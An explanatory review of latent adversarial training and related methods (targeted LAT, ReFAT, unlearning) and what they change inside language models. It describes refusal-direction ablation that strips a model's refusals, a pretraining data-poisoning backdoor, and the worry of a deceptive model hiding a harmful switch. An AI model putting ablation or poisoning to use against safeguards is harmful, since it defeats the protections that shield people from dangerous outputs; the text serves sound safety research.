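# What latent adversarial training does to the internal representations of language models

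## Background: behaviour, internal representations and what it means to remove something

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a language model to keep giving the desired output while an optimisation procedure adds small perturbations to its hidden activations, the vectors it computes between input and output. Ordinary adversarial training alters the input text instead. Researchers have used LAT to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably, to remove behaviours that an attacker has planted, and to make models lose dangerous knowledge. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that LAT would help remove the internal circuitry behind an unwanted behaviour, because activations represent text at a higher level of abstraction than the words themselves. Better behaviour in tests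 is only indirect evidence for this hypothesis, which is about what happens inside the model.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Each part adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, rather than overwriting its input. The stream after any layer therefore equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI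 from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the stream as a shared communication channel, since later layers can read what earlier ones wrote to it. Sheshadri and colleagues apply their perturbations to this stream.

An activation with a few thousand entries is a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions. A direction in that space can represent a property if activations lie further along it when the property is present and pushing them along it changes the model's behaviour to match. Refusal is the best-known example. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful one. This gave a candidate vector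 for each layer at each of several token positions, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate validation prompts.

The result is the refusal direction. If r̂ is that direction scaled to length one, replacing every activation x with x − (r̂·x)r̂ removes the part of x that lies along it. After this operation, known as refusal ablation, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. When Arditi and colleagues instead added the vector to the activations of Gemma 7B, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga and called the topic potentially harmful.

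Treating each property as a single direction is a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only representation of it, or a complete one. A training method could therefore remove one such direction and leave the others unchanged.

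Reading activations is harder still if models use superposition, which means storing more features than they have dimensions, so that the features overlap. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, though a widely used one. Researchers respond to it with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will have one recognisable meaning. A probe is a simpler tool. It is a classifier, often linear, that researchers train on activations to test whether the activations contain a given piece of information. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) points out, it provides no evidence either way about whether the model uses it.

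### Adversarial training and its three targets

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, which make confident mistakes when someone changes an image too slightly for a person to notice. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes the remedy as two nested steps, repeated many times. The inner step finds the perturbation, within a fixed size limit, that most harms the model's performance on an example, and the outer step updates the model's weights to perform better under that perturbation. For language models, the inner step usually searches for harmful wordings, but it can cover only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so the model may still fail on kinds of attack that the search never produced. LAT instead searches for perturbations of the model's internal activations, which can be a harsher stress than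 any text a user would type. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, likens this to a safety factor in construction, where engineers may design a building for five times the load it should ever carry.

Most work on LAT in language models has one of three targets. The first is refusal. For example, Llama-3 70B Instruct refuses to write a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin, but writes it when researchers ablate the model's refusal direction. Developers want models to keep refusing when people use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal.

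The second target is backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor by mixing 250 doctored documents into the pretraining data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The models wrote normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. The doctored documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot directly train the model to behave well when it appears. Ordinary adversarial training is the obvious substitute, but Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which it could even strengthen a backdoor.

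The third target is knowledge, and training meant to remove it is called unlearning. In a well-known example, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget the Harry Potter books, using text in which generic content replaced the books' names and terms. The resulting model did 77% worse than the original on their own measure of how well a model continues Potter-related passages. The practical use of such methods is to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

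### Why fine-tuning may only suppress

Ordinary fine-tuning can produce the desired behaviour in all three cases, at least on typical inputs. The suspicion that it changes little inside the model comes largely from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), which studied small transformers on tasks simple enough to show what the model was computing. In one task, Jain, Kirk and colleagues pretrained a model to count how often the letters a, b and c occurred in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one.

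Where pretraining had included few examples of counting b, the models relied on the shortcut, so they did well while the link between the two letters held and poorly once Jain and colleagues broke it. The ability to count a survived fine-tuning at a low learning rate (small changes to the weights at each step). Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons was enough to make the models count a again, and a linear probe could still read the count of a from the activations. Jain and colleagues call what fine-tuning added a "wrapper", a small, localised transformation of the output of an old capability that the model still computes.

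They then tested a task closer to ordinary language. They pretrained models on children's stories, some with plot twists, fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, and then retrained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. One fine-tuning recipe, used at two learning rates, reduced twists to 12% of stories, which was also the control's starting rate, so these models can be compared fairly. After 30 steps of retraining, the two fine-tuned models wrote twists in 44% and 56% of stories, against 31% for the control. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 81% against 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. A model that had lost the ability should have relearned it no faster than one that never had it.

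This evidence is limited because the models were small and Jain and colleagues studied gentle fine-tuning, with learning rates well below those of pretraining. At the higher of their two rates, the old count sometimes could no longer be recovered with probes, and the attention patterns sometimes changed. Retraining also did not always revive the ability quickly. In the least favourable counting condition, it took about 3,000 steps to restore perfect accuracy, compared with 4,500 for a model that started without the ability. A wrapper is therefore a common outcome of light fine-tuning, but stronger methods may change the underlying ability.

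Other work broadly fits the wrapper picture, but not always in detail. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, had made its output less toxic. The weight vectors that promote toxic words were still there, almost unchanged. The new behaviour came from tiny shifts across the whole network, so the change was shallow but not confined to a handful of neurons. For chat models, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) cites work arguing that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a reply. Sheshadri and colleagues took the wrapper picture as a reason to try LAT. If the unwanted machinery is still in place, a search over activations should be able to switch it back on, and the model can then be trained against it directly.

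### Erased or disconnected

When a model stops producing something, the information behind it may have been erased from the model, or it may only have been disconnected, so that it is still present but no longer drives the output. The model's outputs can look identical in both cases.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used networks small enough to distinguish a hidden feature from a deleted one. Each network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, so the features have to share space. In one set of 100 networks, two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions. The researchers trained these networks to stop outputting B while keeping the encoding of the input fixed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the output's ability to signal B fell to 0.505. Restoring a single number, the bias on B's output, to its earlier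 value raised the score to 0.815. B had only been disconnected, as expected, because the encoding could not change. In a second experiment, the encoding could change at the same rate as the rest of the network. Restoring the bias no longer recovered B (0.501), and the score of a linear probe on the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but more flexible predictors could still detect traces of B. There are several intermediate states between a feature missing from the output and one missing from the whole network, and which one a researcher finds depends partly on how thoroughly they look.

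The Harry Potter model shows the same gap at a realistic size. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that the model answered trivia questions about the books roughly as well as the original did, and that on easy questions probes could read the right answer from its activations as accurately as from the original's. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a general reason. A model's earlier layers determine whether its hidden states contain an answer, and its final, decoding part determines whether that answer appears in the output, so training can keep the answer out of the output without removing it from the hidden states.

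Researchers disagree on what counts as erasure. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without a change to the weights. Several unlearning methods meet that standard, even though light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. A stricter definition, which is the relevant one for internal representations, requires the information itself to be gone. This is much harder to establish, because a probe may miss information simply by being too simple, and knowledge can survive in the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that supposedly erased knowledge resurfaced after fine-tuning on unrelated data. Models that never learned the material are a useful comparison. Barez and colleagues describe 6.9-billion-parameter language models pretrained on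 data from which text on biological threats had been filtered out. Those models remained resistant after 10,000 steps of training on such text.

### Concept-like or perturbation-resistant

The other distinction is between concept-like and perturbation-resistant representations, and it applies both to what remains in the model after training and to what training adds. A representation is concept-like if it tracks a category that people recognise, does so across different wordings and contexts, and affects the model's behaviour. It is perturbation-resistant if its effect on the output survives bounded perturbations, regardless of what it encodes. LAT trains directly for perturbation resistance, and it is an open question whether the representations also become concept-like.

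Two models could both refuse to explain how to poison someone but rely on different representations. In the first, refusal depends on a direction in the activations that responds to the intention to hurt a person, whether the request is in English or French, a blunt question or a scene in a novel. This representation is concept-like but fragile, because the signal is weak and a slight push on the activations cancels it. In the second, refusal depends on a direction that responds to the names of toxic chemicals, so the model refuses a question about storing bleach safely but fails to refuse a request to poison a neighbour with "something from the garden". This signal is so strong, and repeated in so many layers, that no perturbation of the permitted size can switch it off. The second model would do very well in a test of robustness to latent attacks, but its representation would be no closer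 to the concept of harm.

The hope that the two properties might go together comes from research on images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that the loss of an adversarially trained network is most sensitive to pixels that line up with things people perceive, such as edges. Engstrom and colleagues later compared internal representations. For a standard network, they could easily construct two images that looked entirely different but had nearly the same representation. For an adversarially trained one, images with similar representations also looked similar, and maximising a single component of the representation produced patterns people could recognise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, cautions that such claims rest mostly on visualisations.

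Engstrom and colleagues' explanation also depends on how people see images. People do not notice small changes to pixels, so a network that learns to ignore those changes becomes more like human vision in that respect. Nobody perceives a residual stream, and there is no human standard for which changes to an activation should not matter. If LAT makes a language model's representations more recognisable, it must do so for some other reason.

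## How the three training methods work

LAT has an untargeted and a targeted form, and refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) is closely related. The three methods differ in how they choose the change to the model's activations. Untargeted LAT searches for the change that most damages the desired answer, while targeted LAT searches for one that produces a particular unwanted answer. ReFAT ablates the refusal direction without searching. Except for one of the unlearning losses, the training objectives depend only on the model's outputs, so any effect on its representations is indirect.

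### The objective of untargeted LAT

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) divides the model into two parts at the layer whose activations are perturbed. The first part, the feature extractor f, turns an input x into activations f(x). The second part, g, turns those activations into an output. The whole model is therefore g(f(x)), and θ denotes the weights of both parts.

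Ordinary fine-tuning starts from examples, each with an input xᵢ and a desired output yᵢ, and from a loss L that is large when the model gives yᵢ a low probability. It looks for the weights that make the total of L(g(f(xᵢ)), yᵢ) as small as possible. Ordinary adversarial training changes this loss to L(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ), where δᵢ is the perturbation of the input. LAT moves the perturbation from the input of f to its output:

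min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δᵢ‖ is the length of the perturbation, usually its L2 norm (Euclidean length), and ε is the bound on that length. The maximum is the inner step of adversarial training, and the minimum is the outer step. Every example gets its own perturbation. Since f(x) contains one activation vector for each token, a perturbation can change thousands of numbers at each token it is applied to.

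Applying the perturbation δ to activations instead of input text makes the adversarial search much easier for language models. Text consists of discrete tokens, which cannot be changed by small amounts, so a gradient cannot directly guide a search over wordings. Activations are continuous, so a gradient shows how to change them. Embedding-space adversarial training gets the same benefit by applying δ to the token embeddings before the first layer.

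Perturbing activations instead of inputs also lets the adversary put the model into states that no text would produce. Casper and colleagues consider this an advantage because training can then cover failures that no known input triggers. But training may also cover states that never arise. To limit this, they clip the perturbed activations to between the smallest and largest unperturbed values in the current batch.

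### One training step

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of examples and computes its activations up to the chosen layer. The adversary then adds a perturbation, runs the rest of the model and measures the loss. A backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which shows, for each number in the perturbation, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased. The adversary takes a step of size η in that direction. If the perturbation is now longer than ε, the adversary shrinks it back to length ε without changing its direction:

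δ ← P(δ + η∇L), where P(v) = v if ‖v‖ ≤ ε, and P(v) = εv/‖v‖ otherwise

This procedure is called projected gradient descent, although an untargeted adversary uses it to increase the loss. The adversary repeats it several times while the weights stay fixed. Then the perturbation stays fixed while an ordinary gradient step updates the weights to improve the model's performance under it. For the next batch, the adversary searches again using the updated model. Because each search takes only a few steps and follows the local slope, it finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one.

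Researchers must make several choices when applying LAT. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and got their best results from fairly early ones, layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. Perturbing the residual stream worked better than perturbing activations inside the attention mechanism. Allowing larger changes to neurons whose activations naturally vary more made no clear difference. As a control, they also trained models under random perturbations of the same size, to separate the effect of the adversary's search from that of noise. They acknowledge that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer and that ε is hard to interpret or to set in a principled way. "LAT" therefore covers a family of procedures, and a finding about one LAT model may not hold for another trained with a different layer or bound.

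### Where the idea came from

Image researchers had perturbed hidden layers since at least 2018, mostly to gain robustness to ordinary input attacks with little extra computation. The version for language models also grew out of a more speculative worry that an advanced AI might behave well throughout training but unacceptably on some input its developers might be unable to produce. In 2019, Paul Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task so that it only had to describe a set of possible inputs, not construct one. Evan Hubinger developed the proposal later that year in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, based on research Christiano had mentored at OpenAI. Hubinger's scheme required an overseer that could inspect a model and judge whether it would behave unacceptably, which in turn required better tools for looking inside models.

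*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) replaces the overseer with a much simpler program, the Surgeon, which edits the activations of the model being trained, the Agent, to make it perform badly. The Agent then trains to perform well despite the edits. Jermyn's example is an Agent that turns harmful only when its input contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. An adversary limited to inputs would have to solve the problem to trigger the harmful behavior, but the Surgeon only has to find the change in activations that the solution would cause.

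An unrestricted Surgeon would always win. If the goal is a model that never writes the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the final layer towards that word, and the Agent learns nothing useful. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it change only perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. A reader objected to the limit on individual changes, because the switch might be a single activation that needs a large push, and proposed limiting the total change instead. The Surgeon could then make a few large edits or many small ones. The L2 bound in later work is a limit of this kind.

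Another exchange under *Latent Adversarial Training* anticipated the question of concept-like and perturbation-resistant representations. A reader asked why this training would not simply make the Agent's internals more "encrypted", so that the dangerous switch would still exist but the Surgeon could no longer find it. Jermyn agreed that the training favours internals that are harder to attack. The hope was that the Agent would become robust in a better way, by recognising a stray thought such as "kill people" as one it should not act on. The training objective does not distinguish between these outcomes, since both lower the loss.

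Casper and colleagues, who credit all three authors, turned the idea into the min-max objective above and tested it on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Jermyn thought LAT had to start before a model learned to deceive, because a deceptive model might hide its switch too well. Casper and colleagues instead apply LAT as fine-tuning to models that have already learned the unwanted behaviour.

They also state explicitly that their threat model, meaning the danger they want to defend against, does not include an attacker who can edit activations. A user can type text into a deployed model but cannot add a vector to its residual stream, and someone with full access to the weights could fine-tune the model instead. The latent attack is used in training to make the model robust to backdoor triggers, jailbreaks and other inputs that developers failed to foresee. Resistance to latent perturbations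 is only a proxy for this robustness, since a model could become very good at withstanding the perturbations it met in training and still fail on an unfamiliar prompt.

### Targeted LAT

The untargeted adversary succeeds whenever its perturbation makes the desired answer unlikely. If the desired answer is a refusal, the adversary can succeed by making the model explain how to build a bomb or by making it produce gibberish. Training the model to resist perturbations that cause gibberish may have little effect on whatever produces the bomb instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues later built a more specific adversary, which Casper and colleagues had left to future work.

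In their experiments on refusal, each training example consists of a harmful prompt x, a harmless completion c, which refuses, and a harmful completion r, which complies. Language models wrote all three parts. The harmful completions came from Zephyr-7B-Beta, a model fine-tuned to be helpful, and the refusals from Llama-2-7B-chat. If P(r) and P(c) are the probabilities the model gives to the two completions under the perturbation, the adversary minimises

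attack loss = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

The first term pulls the model toward the harmful completion, and the second pushes it away from the harmless one. The weight update then minimises the same expression with the completions exchanged:

defence loss = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

The "away" term has the most effect when the model is likely to give the harmful completion. If that completion has a probability of 0.9, the term adds about 2.3 to the defence loss, compared with about 0.1 at a probability of 0.1. Unlike in untargeted LAT, the attack loss is not exactly the negative of the defence loss. Training alternates between minimising the two losses.

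The adversary perturbs only the activations at the prompt's tokens, which affect later tokens through attention. The attack uses the harmful completion, but the defence also uses the harmless one, so a perturbation fitted to the particular words of one completion would not work with the other. The perturbation must therefore change how the model processes the request.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers at once usually worked better, and they settled on four, spaced roughly evenly through the network. For refusal training in Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The adversary optimises the four perturbations together, but each has its own L2 bound. The researchers chose the size of the bound by trying a range of values.

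An L2 bound allows equal movement in every direction, but activations vary much more along some directions than others. A small step in a direction with little variation could therefore produce very unusual activations. In a side experiment on the Harry Potter books, Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the activation space using the main directions of variation in activations on Potter text and its generic rewrites. They hoped this would steer the adversary toward coherent features of the subject. Combined with a restriction on which weight changes training could make, the rescaling led to weaker unlearning but less harm to general ability.

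Training only on harmful prompts could produce a model that refuses everything, so the full loss adds a term for benign data, which Sheshadri and colleagues compute without any perturbation. For Llama-2, they used a supervised term, −log P(y), where y is a good answer to an ordinary request. For Llama-3, they penalised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the original. They found that the KL term generally preserved ability better, and they suggest that it helps most when the benign answers are worse than what the model could already write. Both terms constrain only the model's outputs on benign text, so its activations can change freely as long as the probabilities stay about the same.

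### Adding LAT to preference training and unlearning

Because the perturbation is a separate component, researchers can add it to other training losses. For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues combine it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. If P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, with no perturbation, the defence loss is

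−log σ( β log[P(c)/P₀(c)] − β log[P(r)/P₀(r)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The adversary minimises the same loss with c and r exchanged, so it looks for a perturbation under which the model prefers the harmful answer. On a second dataset, of helpful and unhelpful answers, the model trains with ordinary DPO and no perturbation.

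For unlearning by gradient ascent, the adversary optimises a perturbation to help the model predict the text it should forget. It does this by minimising −log p for each token, where p is the probability of the correct token. The weight update then minimises −log(1 − p) on the same tokens under the same perturbation, plus an ordinary prediction loss on text the model should retain. The Harry Potter experiments use the same adversary but also train the model toward the generic rewrite of the books.

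Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is the exception mentioned at the start, because its loss specifies what the activations should be. At one layer, it pulls the activation for every token of the forbidden text toward a fixed random vector u, and it holds the activations for other text near their original values. With LAT added, the loss for a forbidden token t and a retained token s is

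‖M(t) + δ − k·u‖² + α‖M(s) − M₀(s)‖²

where M is the activation in the model under training, M₀ is the activation in the original, and k and α are constants. The adversary still tries to restore correct prediction of the forbidden text, and it worked best at the layer just before the one RMU targets. At an earlier layer the bound had to be smaller, or the unlearning failed. RMU does shape representations directly, but it gives them a random target. Success would mean that the model's activations on dangerous biology had become less meaningful, not that they had come closer to a concept people recognise.

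### Refusal feature adversarial training

ReFAT replaces the gradient search with a formula. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), the refusal direction is again a difference of means, harmful minus harmless, but each layer has its own, computed from the activations h at the last token of the user's prompt. In what follows, r is that difference and r̂ is r scaled to length one. When Yu and colleagues use ablation as an attack on a finished model, they remove the part of h along r̂ and put an average value in its place:

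h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂ + m r̂

Here m is the average of r̂·h over harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues set r̂·h to zero without this correction. Yu and colleagues added it because harmless prompts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct do not lie near zero along the refusal direction. Setting the component to zero can therefore push an activation outside its usual range without making the prompt look harmless, and this noticeably damaged performance in early small-scale tests. Harmless prompts do lie close to zero in Gemma-2B-it, one of the models Arditi and colleagues studied, which may be why they did not run into the problem.

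Yu and colleagues leave out the correction during training because computing m takes extra time and the correction brought little improvement in preliminary experiments. ReFAT therefore sets the refusal component to zero during training but to the harmless average during testing. The paper's text describes the training operation as removing the refusal direction, as in the formula above without its last term, although the published training loss shows it as H(x) − R, which looks like subtracting the whole difference vector.

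The training data consist of 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 5,000 ordinary conversations, and 150 requests that sound dangerous but are not. For harmful requests, a random draw decides at each step whether to ablate. With ablation probability q, the loss is

−q log P(refusal | x, ablated) − (1 − q) log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | z)

averaged over harmful requests x and harmless requests z. Yu and colleagues chose q = 0.5, which gave the best balance between refusing plain harmful requests and refusing disguised ones. They never ablate on harmless requests. In Llama-3-8B, ablation covers layers 8 to 32, roughly the last three quarters of the network. Since the activations shift as the weights change, they recompute the refusal directions every 4 steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. The finished model runs without any ablation.

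Skipping the search makes sense only if ablation is close to what a search would find. As evidence that it is, Yu and colleagues report that four kinds of successful jailbreak shifted the activations in roughly the opposite direction to r, and that resetting the refusal component to its normal value for harmful prompts mostly stopped the jailbreaks from working. They also compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length, and found that refusal directions taken from the last few layers were among the most damaging to refusal. This comparison is weak evidence that ablation approximates the worst case. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any direction that matters, so beating 99 of them is easy. Comparing ablation with perturbations from a gradient search would have been a more demanding test.

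### One activation under both disturbances

Suppose an activation has only two entries and a harmful request produces h = (3, 4). The refusal direction is r̂ = (1, 0), so the first entry measures refusal and the second represents something else, such as the topic. Harmless requests average 0.5 along the refusal direction.

Ablation first removes the refusal component, 3, leaving (0, 4). It then adds the harmless mean, giving (0.5, 4). ReFAT omits that mean in training, so the model would train on (0, 4).

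Suppose a LAT adversary has a bound of 2 and a step size of 1.5, and the chance of refusal falls fastest when the first entry of the activation decreases. The first step gives the perturbation (−1.5, 0). The second would give (−3, 0), which exceeds the bound, so the projection shortens it to (−2, 0). This changes the activation from (3, 4) to (1, 4).

If the rest of the model refuses only when the first entry is above 2, both disturbances switch refusal off, and the weight update has an error to correct in each case. The same correction will not work for both. Training could make the lower layers produce (6, 4) instead of (3, 4), so that the bounded perturbation would leave (4, 4) and the model would refuse. This would be perturbation resistance in its purest form, because the signal would be stronger but encode nothing new. Ablation would still reduce the first entry to 0.5 or 0, however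 large it had been. To refuse under ablation, the model has to use information outside the refusal direction.

The attacks also adapt differently if training changes the refusal direction. Suppose that training spreads refusal over both entries, so that the direction becomes (0.6, 0.8). A new gradient search would find this direction, and a perturbation of length 2 against it would turn (3, 4) into (1.8, 2.4). ReFAT would continue to ablate the old direction until the next recomputation. It would then reduce (3, 4) to (0, 0) before any correction, because (3, 4) lies exactly along (0.6, 0.8). Refusal could avoid ReFAT's ablation permanently only if it depended on something that the difference of means misses. Real models can change in far more ways than this example allows, and only measurements can show which changes occur.

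### What the methods cost

The search accounts for most of the computation in LAT. Each search step needs a forward pass through the model to compute the output and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Yu and colleagues counted the passes that several methods need for each training step. R2D2, which trains against adversarial text that it finds by repeatedly swapping individual tokens, needed the most.

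| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 1 | 1 |
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | 11 | 11 |
| LAT | 11 | 11 |
| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 |

When the two columns are added together, LAT needs about nine times as many passes as ReFAT, and R2D2 about a thousand times as many. Yu and colleagues give a figure of 1,700 times for R2D2, which matches the forward passes alone. Sheshadri and colleagues calculate that, in their own runs, LAT took 9 times as much computation as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as much. These counts ignore how well the passes run in parallel. R2D2 used only about 36 times as many GPU hours as their LAT method. All the LAT runs fitted on a single GPU and finished in under 12 hours.

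ReFAT saves this compute by skipping the search, so it cannot find weaknesses outside one direction per layer. The ReFAT paper reports jailbreak resistance similar to or better than that of the methods with a search. However, its LAT comparison uses a Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, rather than one trained on the same data.

### Recent variants

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present DeepRefusal, which is similar to ReFAT but applies ablation more widely. Separate random draws determine whether to ablate at each layer and at each token, including response tokens. Some examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model must learn to refuse partway through a response. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they compute a single refusal direction before training and keep it fixed. They had tried updating it during training,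 but the updated direction was unstable and often failed a basic check that adding it causes refusal and removing it prevents refusal. A fixed direction always passes this check in the original model. During training, however, the model may start to use a different direction to refuse, and ablating the old one would then do little to disrupt refusal.

Work on LAT itself has concentrated on reducing the computation it requires. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight search steps take about two-thirds of the computation in LAT. They reduce this by searching on a smaller copy of the model, which leaves out the 25% of MLP neurons that score lowest on activation multiplied by gradient. They call the remaining neurons a "circuit", though the word usually implies that someone has shown what the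 neurons compute, which nobody has done here. Perturbations found on the copy still work on the full model. In their test on Pythia-1.4B, using the smaller copy cut computation by about a fifth but raised the success rate of later attacks from 26% to 33%. Leaving out half the neurons raised it to 89%.

He and colleagues also change what the weight update can alter. They freeze the whole model and train only a small correction at one layer:

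h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R define a few directions in activation space, and the correction replaces the part of h along those directions with a learned value, Wh + b. This has the same form as ablation with the harmless-mean term, except that both the directions and the replacement are learned. Correcting only the last token worked poorly because attention carried the disturbance in from earlier tokens, but performance improved greatly when the correction covered the last 20.

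Together, the two changes cut the computation for each step by 29.6% on average but reduced robustness somewhat. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with both changes to classify film reviews, an attack that searches for adversarial suffixes succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% after full LAT. He and colleagues tested only classifiers, not models that write text. With full LAT, it is unclear whether training erases what the original weights contain or only adds a wrapper around it. The low-rank version can only add a wrapper, because it never changes those weights.

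## Theory and toy models: why robustness might change features

In theory, adversarial training should change a network's representations, even though its objective concerns only outputs. If networks are vulnerable because their features overlap, training against attacks should reduce the overlap, which makes the features easier to interpret. Researchers have tested this argument mostly on toy models and image classifiers. LAT's developers made a separate argument about how abstract a model's internal features are.

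### How overlap helps an adversary

Suppose a network stores two features, A and B, as directions of length one. A is (1, 0) and B is (0.6, 0.8), so they share the first dimension. An input with an amount a of A and an amount b of B produces the activation a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8). A later layer that measures A by projecting onto (1, 0) gets

a + 0.6b

The second term is interference. A network can cope with interference by ignoring small readings. If its threshold is 0.25, an input with no A and a typical 0.3 of B gives a reading of 0.18, which has no effect. An adversary who raises B to 0.5 pushes the reading to 0.3, and the network responds as if A were present. If B were (0, 1), no amount of B would affect the reading, and the adversary would have to change A itself.

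With many features, the reading of feature j is its own amount plus the sum of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ) over all the others, where aᵢ is the amount of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The sum stays small on ordinary inputs, which activate few features at once, but an adversary can activate many. If a hundred features each have an overlap of 0.1 with feature A, raising each of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 per feature to the reading of A, but 0.5 in total.

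*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) made this argument first and found that small networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested it more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence, then used the class directions to calculate which perturbation should work best. Gradient search found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions). When the network had one dimension per class, so the classes did not need to overlap, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

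The same pattern appeared, less cleanly, in vision transformers, which classify images. Stevinson and colleagues compressed the last representation of a ten-class model into two dimensions, and the overlaps then predicted how an attack would affect the classes it did not target (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and leave open how adversarial training changes the arrangement of features.

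### Training against the adversary in toy models

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. In adversarial training, half of the loss came from clean inputs and half from inputs with a perturbation 10% as long as the input. The adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In the pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust network.

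Two of their findings complicate the account. Robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, and vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs. The example above suggests why. If B is (−1, 0), the reading of A is a − b, and a unit that turns negative numbers into zero removes the interference whenever A is absent. B can then still lower the reading when A is present, but it can no longer make A seem present when it is absent. The amount of overlap therefore matters less than its arrangement, and robust training can change one without changing the other much. Eliminating superposition was also difficult, and in *Toy Models of Superposition* it took attacks 80% as long as the input.

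A network can reduce overlap by moving features apart or by storing fewer of them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that robust versions of the same toy networks stored fewer. To see which features they dropped, Elimadi built a dataset of 30 strong features, scaled by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. The weak features represented "non-robust" features, which predict the right answer on clean data but do not survive small perturbations. At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network kept the 30 strong features and dropped the 70 weak ones, while the ordinary network kept all 100 at two of those levels.

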